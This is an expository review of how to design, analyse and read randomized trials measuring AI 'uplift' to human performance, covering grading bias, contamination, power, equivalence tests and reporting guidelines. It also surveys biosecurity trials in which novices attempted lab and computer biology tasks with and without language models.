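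Choosing an AI grader from a different company than the AI in the trial probably wouldn't help much. Żatuchin estimated that models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The larger problem is that all five models in the experiments favoured AI writing.

The order of the descriptions also affected the models' choices. In the runs that recorded the order, models picked the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, so a trial that asks a model to compare two pieces should show every pair in both orders. Showing both orders doesn't remove the preference for AI writing.

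These were older models making a quick choice about sales copy, and a newer model marking legal memos against a detailed rubric may be less biased. Researchers can check for this bias by having people grade a random sample from each arm. If the AI grader scores work 0.1 points higher than people do in the control arm and 0.4 points higher in the treatment arm, it has added 0.3 points to the measured uplift.

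### A procedure for blind grading

1. Copy every piece of work into the same plain template. Remove names, file data and leftovers such as a chatbot's offer of further help, but don't change the wording, because that would change what the graders are scoring. If layout counts towards quality, have a different grader score it from the originals.
2. Give each piece a random code and mix the arms together. Graders should finish one assignment for all participants before starting the next.
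3. Have two people score each piece independently. Neither should have met the participants or answered their questions.
4. Once the scores are final, ask the graders to guess which pieces involved AI.
5. Report how often they were right, separately for each arm.

Trials should ask for guesses about whether AI was used last, because the question makes people look for AI. In one small experiment that Ramos reviewed, people who were told beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't told.

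If the arms are the same size, graders who can't tell which pieces were made with AI will guess right about half the time. On 100 pieces, luck alone would usually give between 40 and 60 correct guesses. Seventy-five correct guesses would mean the graders were not blind in practice, but it wouldn't prove their scores were biased. If AI improved the work, a grader could beat chance by guessing "AI" for the best pieces.

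To test directly for bias, researchers can take some unaided memos, label a random half "written with AI", and give them all to extra graders. Any consistent difference in scores between the halves then comes from the label. *Objection Overruled!* suggests that labels can matter. In its experiments, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but showed no significant preference when they did.

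### When the control arm uses AI

Participants who should be working without AI may use it anyway, which researchers call contamination. It is a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients in the control arm usually can't get the drug. If 20% of controls secretly use the AI and gain as much as the treated participants do, then:

*measured effect = true effect × (1 − 0.20) = 80% of the true effect*

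If the true effect is ten points and 20% of the control group uses AI anyway, the control group's average rises by two points and the measured effect is eight. Dividing eight by 0.8 recovers the true effect, but only if the researchers know how many people cheated. If the share could be anything from 10% to 40%, the true effect could be anything from 8.9 to 13.3 points. The underestimate is also larger if the people who cheat are those with the most to gain. If they gain 20 points each while the average person would gain ten, the measured effect is six.

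Paskov and colleagues collected several precautions from people who run these trials. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network and keep logs. These precautions work best in a supervised room, since a participant at home can use a phone that isn't logged. Blocking search engines and office programs with built-in AI can interfere with legitimate work.

Paying for good results makes participants try as hard as they would at work, but it also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI. One compromise is to pay most of the fee for following the rules and keep the performance bonus small.

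After the trial, researchers can run an amnesty survey, asking control participants whether they used AI and promising that they will lose nothing by admitting it. Some will still deny it, so the share who admit it is best read as a minimum. To make honesty easier, each person can flip a coin in private and answer "yes" if it lands heads, or truthfully if it lands tails, so that nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60% answer "yes", about 20% used AI. The coin makes this estimate less precise. With 100 controls, the margin of error on that 20% is about 19 percentage points.

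Some of the practitioners suggested removing the violators from the data. This is tempting, but it undoes the randomization, because people who cheat differ from people who don't. Suppose 20 of 100 controls find the work hard and would score 40 unaided, while the other 80 score 65. The unaided average is 60, and the AI would add ten points for anyone. The 20 strugglers use it secretly and score 50:

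| Analysis | Control average | Treatment average | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Cheats stay in | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Researchers remove the cheats | 65 | 70 | 5 |

Removing the control participants who used AI makes the estimate worse, because the treatment arm still includes people who struggled and the control arm no longer does. If the strongest participants had been the ones who cheated, removing them would make the uplift look too large. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect (here, eight points) as the main result, and an estimate corrected for who actually used AI only as a secondary one.

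### Colleagues who share what they learn

A control participant can benefit from AI without using it. A treated lawyer might give a colleague in the control arm a template that the AI wrote, or a tip she picked up from it. This kind of spillover makes the uplift look smaller than it is. But if treated programmers produce twice as much code and their colleagues in the control arm have to review it, the colleagues get less of their own work done, which makes the uplift look larger.

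Researchers usually randomize whole teams or offices instead of individuals, which keeps most of the sharing within one arm. But ten offices of twenty people give much less information than 200 unconnected people, because colleagues resemble one another. When the trial is a set of exercises, researchers can more easily recruit people who don't know each other or schedule the arms at different times. In the Los Angeles court trial, the researchers put the arms in separate rooms.

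Randomizing tasks instead of people still allows spillover, because a developer can learn a trick from the AI on one task and use it on a later task done without AI.

### Models that change during the study

A company can update a model during a trial, often without telling anyone, and changing its safety filters or tools can matter as much as changing the model itself. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If everyone in the treatment arm switches on the same day, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. An uplift of ten points before the update and 16 after it might average 13, which is not the effect of either version. If only some participants get the update, differences between people are mixed up with differences between versions.

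A new public model can also affect the control arm, because more people may break the rules to use it or because it may improve the AI in their ordinary software. Researchers should therefore enrol both arms at the same pace. If most controls finish in March and most treated participants in May, a difference between the arms could partly reflect the difference in timing.

The best protection against the model changing mid-trial is a promise from the provider to keep a fixed version available until the trial ends. Without one, researchers can record the version and settings for every session and give the model the same twenty test questions each morning. If the answers suddenly change, for example to a run of refusals, researchers can analyze the results before and after that point separately, though the estimate for each part will be less precise. They could also run an open-weight model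 on their own computers, where nobody else can change it. This only helps if the open model is capable enough for the question the trial is meant to answer.

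## Sample size, analysis and reporting

Many uplift studies are small even before anyone splits the results at a model update. A small trial can miss real effects, and it tends to exaggerate the ones it finds. With 55 people in each arm, the median size Paskov and colleagues reported, a difference must reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true uplift is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the AI's favour will be nearly double that or more.

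### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Designers usually aim for 80%. When people either succeed or fail at a task, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

*people per arm = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with AI that the designer wants to detect. The value of *b* depends on the power and is 0.842 for 80% power. The value of *a* depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm if the AI has no effect. A two-sided test needs more people than a one-sided test because it tests for harm as well as improvement.

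Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and the designer wants to detect a rise to 10%. The fraction is (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = 55, which gives:

| Significance level | a | (a + b)² | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% | 1.645 | 6.18 | 340 |
| Two-sided 5% | 1.960 | 7.85 | 432 |
| Two-sided 0.5% | 2.807 | 13.31 | 732 |

Exact tests, which are safer when successes are rare, need about a tenth more people. These numbers are so large because successes are rare. At the one-sided 5% level, detecting a doubling of the success rate takes only 31 people per arm if the rate starts at 30%, but about 1,800 if it starts at 1%.

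The success rate without AI is therefore the most important guess in the calculation, and it can be far off. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of tasks modelling the making of a virus. Half could use language models as well as the internet. The team planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which gave 90% power with 75 people per arm. Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without the models and four with them. The team calculates that at success rates this low, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

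Pilot tests and expert advice had suggested that the work would be easier than it was. A small pilot can't estimate the success rate precisely, because one success among 20 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. It is safer to calculate the sample size for several plausible rates and plan for one of the worse ones.

### When each person does several tasks

These formulas assume that every result is independent, but two tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other. If a trial assigns each person to one arm and collects *m* results from her, the designer has to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

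*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r*

The correlation *r* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. The same formula applies to offices or teams. If *r* is 0.05 and a firm randomizes ten offices of twenty lawyers, the design effect is 1.95, so the 200 lawyers provide as much information as about 103 independent ones.

METR's first trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks, or about 15 tasks each. If *r* had been 0.2 and METR had given AI to eight of the developers for all their tasks, the design effect would have been about 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 246 tasks would then have been worth about 64 independent ones.

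METR avoided this loss by randomizing tasks. A slow developer then lengthens the times both with and without AI, so much of the difference between people cancels out. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that when each person's results are split evenly between the conditions, the design effect falls to 1 − *r*. With *r* at 0.2, the 246 tasks would give as much precision as about 308 independent tasks. But METR randomized each task separately, which doesn't guarantee an even split. For such a design, the paper's formula gives an average of about 246, unless the analysis adjusts for who did each task.

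More tasks can't fully make up for a small number of people, because AI may help some people more than others. Suppose its effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 16 developers, the estimated average effect for developers in general will have a margin of error of about ten points, even if each completes a thousand tasks. When Becker and colleagues calculated their interval in several ways, allowing for similarities between tasks by the same developer made little difference, while also treating the developers as a random sample made the interval somewhat wider.

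The drawback of task-level randomization is spillover between a person's own tasks. If AI cuts a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, and tricks learned from it cut the unaided tasks to 96, the measured saving is 17% instead of 20%. Tiredness can also distort the comparison. METR's developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have done the unaided ones when they were fresh. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. Assigning the task order at random removes this problem. If the AI is likely to teach people something lasting, it is better to randomize people, although this requires a larger sample.

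### Analysing times

A few very long tasks can dominate an average, so researchers often analyse the logarithm of the time. Becker and colleagues used this equation:

*log(time) = constant + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + noise*

Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so *e*^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. METR's interval of 2% to 39% is lopsided around the estimate of 19% because it is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale.

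Analyzing times on the log scale can give a different result from comparing plain averages. Suppose AI cuts a 20-minute task to ten minutes but lengthens a four-hour task by 10%, to 264 minutes. Total time rises by 5%, from 260 minutes to 274. On the log scale, the two ratios of 0.5 and 1.1 average to 0.74, a saving of 26%. The log figure describes a typical task, while the total matters more to whoever pays for the hours. The two can differ unless AI changes all tasks by about the same percentage, so a study should report both.

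Including the developers' forecasts in the equation makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for some of the variation in task difficulty. If a measure taken before the random draw has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the necessary sample by about 36% (0.6²). The forecasts in METR's trial had roughly that correlation with actual times. A measure taken after the draw is unsafe to adjust for because the AI may already have affected it.

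### Dropouts, missing data and several outcomes

Hong and colleagues' main result was the intention-to-treat effect, so they counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. They also ran a second analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. These were the results for one task, keeping human cells alive and growing:

| People analysed | Success with language models | Success without | One-sided p-value |
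|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| 128 regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. A reader who saw only the second row would conclude that the models helped. They may well have, but having a chatbot might have affected who kept coming after the draw, so the first row is safer to rely on.

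Counting a dropout as a failure makes sense for success rates but not for times or quality scores. For those, the analyst has to fill in or model the missing values, then check how much the result depends on that choice. At the end of METR's trial, 27 tasks had not been through code review, so nobody knew how long the developers would have spent on corrections. Becker and colleagues filled in the average correction time for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and nine without. They then assumed an hour for one condition and no time for the other, and vice versa. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

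That check doesn't cover tasks that developers never finished. There were 13 of these, split almost evenly between the conditions, and developers deliberately dropped another 24, often because they were too hard. METR asked the developers and reviewed the dropped tasks by hand, and found no sign that developers dropped them because AI was banned.

Measuring several outcomes raises the same problem as trying several subgroup splits. With four independent outcomes and an AI that has no effect, the probability that at least one outcome is significant at the 5% level is 19%. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of outcomes, so each of the four would need a p-value below 0.0125. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their four secondary outcomes, arguing that each measures a separate laboratory skill. This position is common, and defensible if readers want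 to know about each skill. But the p-value of 0.025 in the table is above the corrected threshold, which is another reason to treat that result as a lead for later work.

### A plan registered before anyone sees the data

A registered plan specifies one primary outcome, the sample size, the statistical test, the rules for excluding people, the treatment of missing data and when recruitment will stop. Each of these choices can change the result, so researchers should make them before they know which choice favours the AI. For example, a team that checks its results five times during the trial, and stops as soon as they are significant at 5%, has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

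Plans can change for good reasons. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan after it started. Between the two registrations, they switched to an exact test because so few people were succeeding. They also lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial ended. They reported both changes and made them while still blind to who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen them to produce a particular answer.

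The Vincent AI and o1-preview trial was registered late, and the field for the smallest effect it could detect is blank in its AEA RCT Registry entry. Without that number, when the trial found no significant change in an outcome, such as the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, readers can't tell whether it had a fair chance of detecting one.

### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

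In Hong and colleagues' trial, the success rate on the core tasks was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

To show that an effect is small, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide on a margin, which is the largest effect they would be willing to ignore. They then test whether the effect is below the top of the margin and whether it is above the bottom. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here are four invented results with a margin of five percentage points either way:

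| 90% interval for uplift, in points | Does AI have an effect? | Is the effect within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| +6 to +14 | Yes | No |
| −8 to +7 | Unclear | Unclear |
| −3 to +2 | Unclear | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes |

The results in the second and third rows are both "not significant", but only the third is good evidence that the AI makes little difference. Hong and colleagues' result belongs in the second row, because its 90% interval, calculated by a standard method, runs from about −8 to +5.4 points.

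The margin needs as much thought as the test. When 5% of people succeed unaided, a five-point margin would allow that rate to double, but tighter margins require more people. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 325 people per arm for a five-point margin and about 2,000 for a two-point one. Sometimes only one direction matters. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, the researchers wanted to rule out a large increase in missed cancers, so they could use a one-sided version of the equivalence test, called a non-inferiority test, which needs fewer people.

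### Thirty-three guidelines and a stricter threshold

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues published the most detailed rules for uplift studies in May 2026, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Its five principles are the four kinds of validity described at the start and transparency, which includes letting others check the work. Its 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions, including measuring participants' skill before random assignment and reporting harms such as loss of skill.

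The transparency principle has four levels:

1. Disclosure: the researchers state what they did, including which model and prompts they used.
2. Sharing: they publish the data, code and materials.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the shared material is complete and that the code produces the reported results.
4. Repeatability: others rerun the same analysis, try different reasonable analyses of the same data, or repeat the study with new people.

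The last of these checks is the hardest for uplift studies, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone tries.

The most contentious guideline is to use a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects. Kelly and colleagues argue that early studies set precedents and that researchers have many chances to pick a favourable analysis. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 80% power at the 5% level, and the AI has a real effect in 20 of them. They will find 16 of the real effects and report about four false ones, so a fifth of their discoveries are wrong. At the 0.5% level with the same sample sizes, about 4% of their discoveries are wrong, but power falls to 50%, so they miss ten real effects instead of four.

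Restoring the power lost to a stricter significance level takes about 70% more people. A trial designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would need 600 extra participants across the two arms. Choi and colleagues paid law students $300 each, so 600 more would add $180,000 in fees. Hong and colleagues' participants had 39 four-hour sessions, so 600 more would add about $1.9 million in wages at an assumed $20 an hour, before laboratory costs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that power matters less when a study sets out to describe how people work with AI, though it concedes that a larger study is more likely to capture what matters. Where missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, a stricter level guards against the less serious error.

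Kelly and colleagues allow a looser significance level for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also advise researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of passing or failing it. Researchers who run a costly trial and get a p-value of 0.03 can then report the result as suggestive, give its interval, and let readers decide. That seems a better use of the guideline than ruling out trials whose researchers can't afford to recruit 1,464 people. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that small teams may struggle to meet the demands, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

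Two older standards overlap with theirs:

| Standard | Written for | Gap for uplift studies |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of medical trials of AI | Assumes a fixed system and clinical outcomes |
| STREAM (ChemBio) | AI companies' reports of chemical and biological tests | Covers benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies |
| Kelly and colleagues | Uplift studies in any field | New, untested and demanding |

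CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the usual checklist for reporting medical trials, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. It covers what to report, while Kelly and colleagues also cover how to design the study and how strong the evidence should be. They ask for a completed CONSORT-AI checklist, or its equivalent for trial protocols, as a supplement.

Company reports often leave out much more basic facts. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that it is hard to tell from these reports whether participants had a day or a week. If details could help an attacker, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the company show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

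### Who paid, and who could stop publication

A well-analysed trial can still mislead if an interested party decided what to test or whether to publish. Suppose a seller runs five trials of a useless tool, with 100 people in each arm, and publishes only the best one. On average, the published trial will show an uplift of 0.16 standard deviations, and readers can't tell from the paper that the other four trials were run.

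Funding is the easiest interest to check. Schwarcz and colleagues list two law firms and the two law schools as funders of the Vincent AI trial. Law firms buy such tools, so they have less reason than vLex, which sells Vincent AI, to want a flattering result.

Who controls the tasks, the data and publication can matter more than who funds the trial. The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies. They advised on the design but had no authority over it. An independent statistician made the random draw, and the team published its analysis code. However, an advisory board that included representatives of two funders assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Such a board is reasonable when results could help someone make a weapon, and the paper was published, but it would be better if nobody connected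 to a funder took part in that decision. Researchers who depend on a company for access can ask for a contract that guarantees their right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues were told that getting one depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

Participants can also have a stake in the result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a statistically significant benefit from AI agents in reproducing the results of 20 research papers, but all five participants were coauthors of the study. The team acknowledges this problem and published detailed session logs, which others can use to check what the participants did but not how hard they tried.

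### A checklist for reading an uplift study

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | It leaves out the people, tasks, AI version or comparison |
| Who chose the tasks, and when? | The seller chose them, or participants could hold some back |
| What did the control arm work with? | "No AI" without a list of what was allowed |
| Who took part? | Students stand in for experts, or participants wrote the study |
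| How did people or tasks get AI? | They chose it themselves |
| Did the researchers measure both quality and time? | Only one, or only a ratio of the two |
| Does the time include checking and repair? | The clock stops at the first draft |
| Did graders know who had AI? | The report doesn't say |
| How many controls used AI anyway? | Nobody checked, or the researchers removed them |
| Did the model change during the study? | No version or dates |
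| How small an effect could the study detect? | No power calculation, or one based on hopeful success rates |
| Does the analysis allow for several results per person? | It treats 200 tasks by ten people as 200 people |
| Who is missing from the results? | The arms lost different numbers, or the main result covers only those who finished |
| Did registration come before the data? | No plan, or a primary outcome that differs from it |
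| How wide is the interval? | "No effect" rests on a p-value alone |
| Who paid, who held the data and who could stop publication? | A company with a stake in the result, or no answer |

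## What trials of AI help with dangerous tasks did and found

The same questions apply to trials that test whether AI would help somebody cause serious harm, except that researchers can't let anyone attempt the real task. They substitute harmless laboratory work, exam-style questions, or a written plan that experts grade and nobody carries out. The results are better evidence about real danger when the substitute closely resembles the real task.

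Biology has had the most attention. According to a researcher's note published by METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing laboratory problems in their own specialties. That was a benchmark result, so it didn't show whether a chatbot could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

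The largest public trial of AI help with dangerous tasks is by Hong and colleagues. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It proved too small, but its design was otherwise unusually careful.

None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four fifths were undergraduates, half came from the biological sciences, and those who took a reasoning test scored about one standard deviation above the general average. "Novice" here means a bright student who is new to the laboratory rather than a random member of the public.

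All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to an arm. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and databases. They could read online forums but not post on them, and Active Site blocked email, messaging and every AI tool it knew of, including the AI answers in search engines. The 77 people in the treatment arm had the same resources plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Active Site added new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

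There were five tasks: measuring out small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. The instructions gave a goal but no method, and participants had to pick their materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked.

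Participants knew which arm they were in, but almost nobody else did. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf" and labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers, who had no part in the grading or analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from different arms together before anyone tested them. Few people in the control arm seem to have used AI. Four admitted in the exit survey to occasional help from it, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

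These are the success rates, counting everyone who was randomized:

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
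| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The treatment arm did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference is statistically significant. The last row is the planned main result, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome. Two more completions in the treatment arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

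The main result also depended heavily on how many exceptionally able people each arm happened to get, because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Only participants who had kept cells alive could attempt the virus task. If success with the virus had been unrelated to success with DNA, about two people in each arm would have completed the sequence of tasks, but five did in the control arm and four in the treatment arm.

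The clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive. Half of the treatment arm had succeeded by day 31, while the control arm took until day 45 to reach that point. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with the models and four without them. Access to the models multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This is similar to the difference between participants one standard deviation apart on the reasoning test, where the higher scorers had odds about 1.9 times as high, though that figure is only a correlation.

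### Partial progress and a pooled estimate

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many participants reached each one. The treatment arm was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of the DNA task.

Twenty-one out of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Somebody who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so an early lead carries through the rest. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this by using the furthest step each person reached. Under that model, the probability that the language models helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

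How much partial progress matters depends on whether participants would have finished if they had had more than eight weeks. The control arm took 45 days to reach a 50% success rate on one of the easier tasks, so many people in both arms probably ran out of time. With a year, they might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck at the same point.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, on the assumption that AI's effect on one laboratory task is evidence about its effect on others. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a further task of the same general kind, the model predicts that people with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If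 the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

The forecast interval for a single new task and the interval for the main result (0.24 to 2.62) have the same upper end only by coincidence. The main result is the raw comparison of four completions with five. When the researchers applied the model to the core sequence, the estimate rose from 0.79 to 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), because the sequence's nine completions carry little weight next to the results of all the other tasks.

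The pooled estimate is probably a better guess than the raw one because it uses far more of the data. It is less reliable as an upper limit on how much AI could help. Hong and colleagues write that it likely rules out a more than 2.6-fold effect on a typical task, but five tasks are too few to show much about how widely the effect varies between tasks. Modest gains per task can also compound over a long project. If three unrelated tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. The lower estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence suggests that gains didn't compound this way here, probably because the DNA task showed no gain and the same people kept succeeding.

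Specialists had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The respondents forecast that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the treatment arm would complete the core sequence, and both figures were too high. But the ratio of the two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside both of the trial's intervals, so the trial is much stronger evidence against the forecasters' view of how hard the work is than against their view of how much AI helps.

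### What participants did with the models

People in the treatment arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images to a model. Yet participants in both arms most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to hold an instrument by watching somebody do it.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a problem for using surveys to measure uplift, because the two groups disagreed most at the end, when they had the most experience of the work.

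Participants who used AI more weren't detectably more successful with cells. This is weak evidence about the value of practice, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. Still, the result fits the researchers' suspicion that four hours of training had not taught participants to use the models as effectively as possible. They suggest that later trials train people more intensively and more often.

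The trial also made the work easier than it would be for somebody acting alone. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues rightly warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could enable. The models had no filters, but their users were beginners with a fixed schedule and no specialized software.

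### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily pick up from text. If so, a better chatbot wouldn't help much. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND checked this explanation against the chat transcripts and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), concentrates on the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to decide on a computer which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and by what method.

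Sixty people in the treatment arm requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis instead coded what each person used in the last attempt recorded in the notebook. By that measure, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method.

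| | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded by hand | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate by hand | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilful they were. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed. On this task, making a workable plan was therefore a larger obstacle than carrying it out. Language models should be good at this kind of planning, but they often gave wrong advice about it.

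Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and that people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The recoding adds a count of the failures that the planning step might explain.

Good advice would probably not have doubled the success rate. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people, or 32% of the whole treatment arm, would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the control arm. That ratio of about 1.75 is a generous estimate, because the people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more careful than the rest, and so more likely to succeed by hand as well. The counts also cover only the treatment arm. Working out how much of the missing uplift came from bad advice would require knowing how often people without AI chose the wrong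 pieces.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written prompts much better. If so, repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift. This prediction is based on the quality of the models' answers, and no new beginners have tested it in this laboratory. Participants might still ignore good advice or fail to carry it out, as 17 of the 29 with workable plans did.

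SecureBio had taken a side in this debate before the reanalysis came out. Nine days earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. Mak worked on both pieces. This is a possible source of bias, but the central finding leaves fairly little room for opinion because it depends on whether the notebook lists the right pieces.

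The reanalysis doesn't show that tacit knowledge is unimportant. It covers only one of the three core tasks, and the other two, keeping cells alive and producing the virus, depend more on technique. Most people with a workable plan for the DNA still did not succeed within eight weeks.

### The same generation of models on a screen

A second study, published in the same month as the laboratory trial, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were long assignments that involved programming. People had up to 13 hours for the longest.

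The study tested two groups differently. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long assignment each, in one condition. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's laboratory.

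Accuracy was about 5% among novices without language models and just over 17% among those with them, about three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of percentages when success is rare in both groups, but 17% is too high for that.

With AI, novices' scores on a test of practical virology rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts averaged without AI. On a test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10% to 41%, compared with 31% for experts. Experts stayed ahead on a test of molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

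The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model can outscore a rushed specialist, but not that the novice could replace a specialist.

AI gave an advantage on every set of problems except a long virology assignment, where people averaged 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, so the hardest part, finding it, was already done. Providing source material can remove much of what AI would otherwise contribute. The researchers had also accidentally left out a required section of the instructions.

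On several sets of problems, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who could consult models. People who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, although 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers. When someone can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, checking is as likely to make their answer worse as better.

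Novices with AI scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 21% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is valuable on open-ended problems. The higher score could also have come from participants finding the questions online. A few discovered that questions from the exam were posted in full on the web, and the researchers stopped using it early for that reason.

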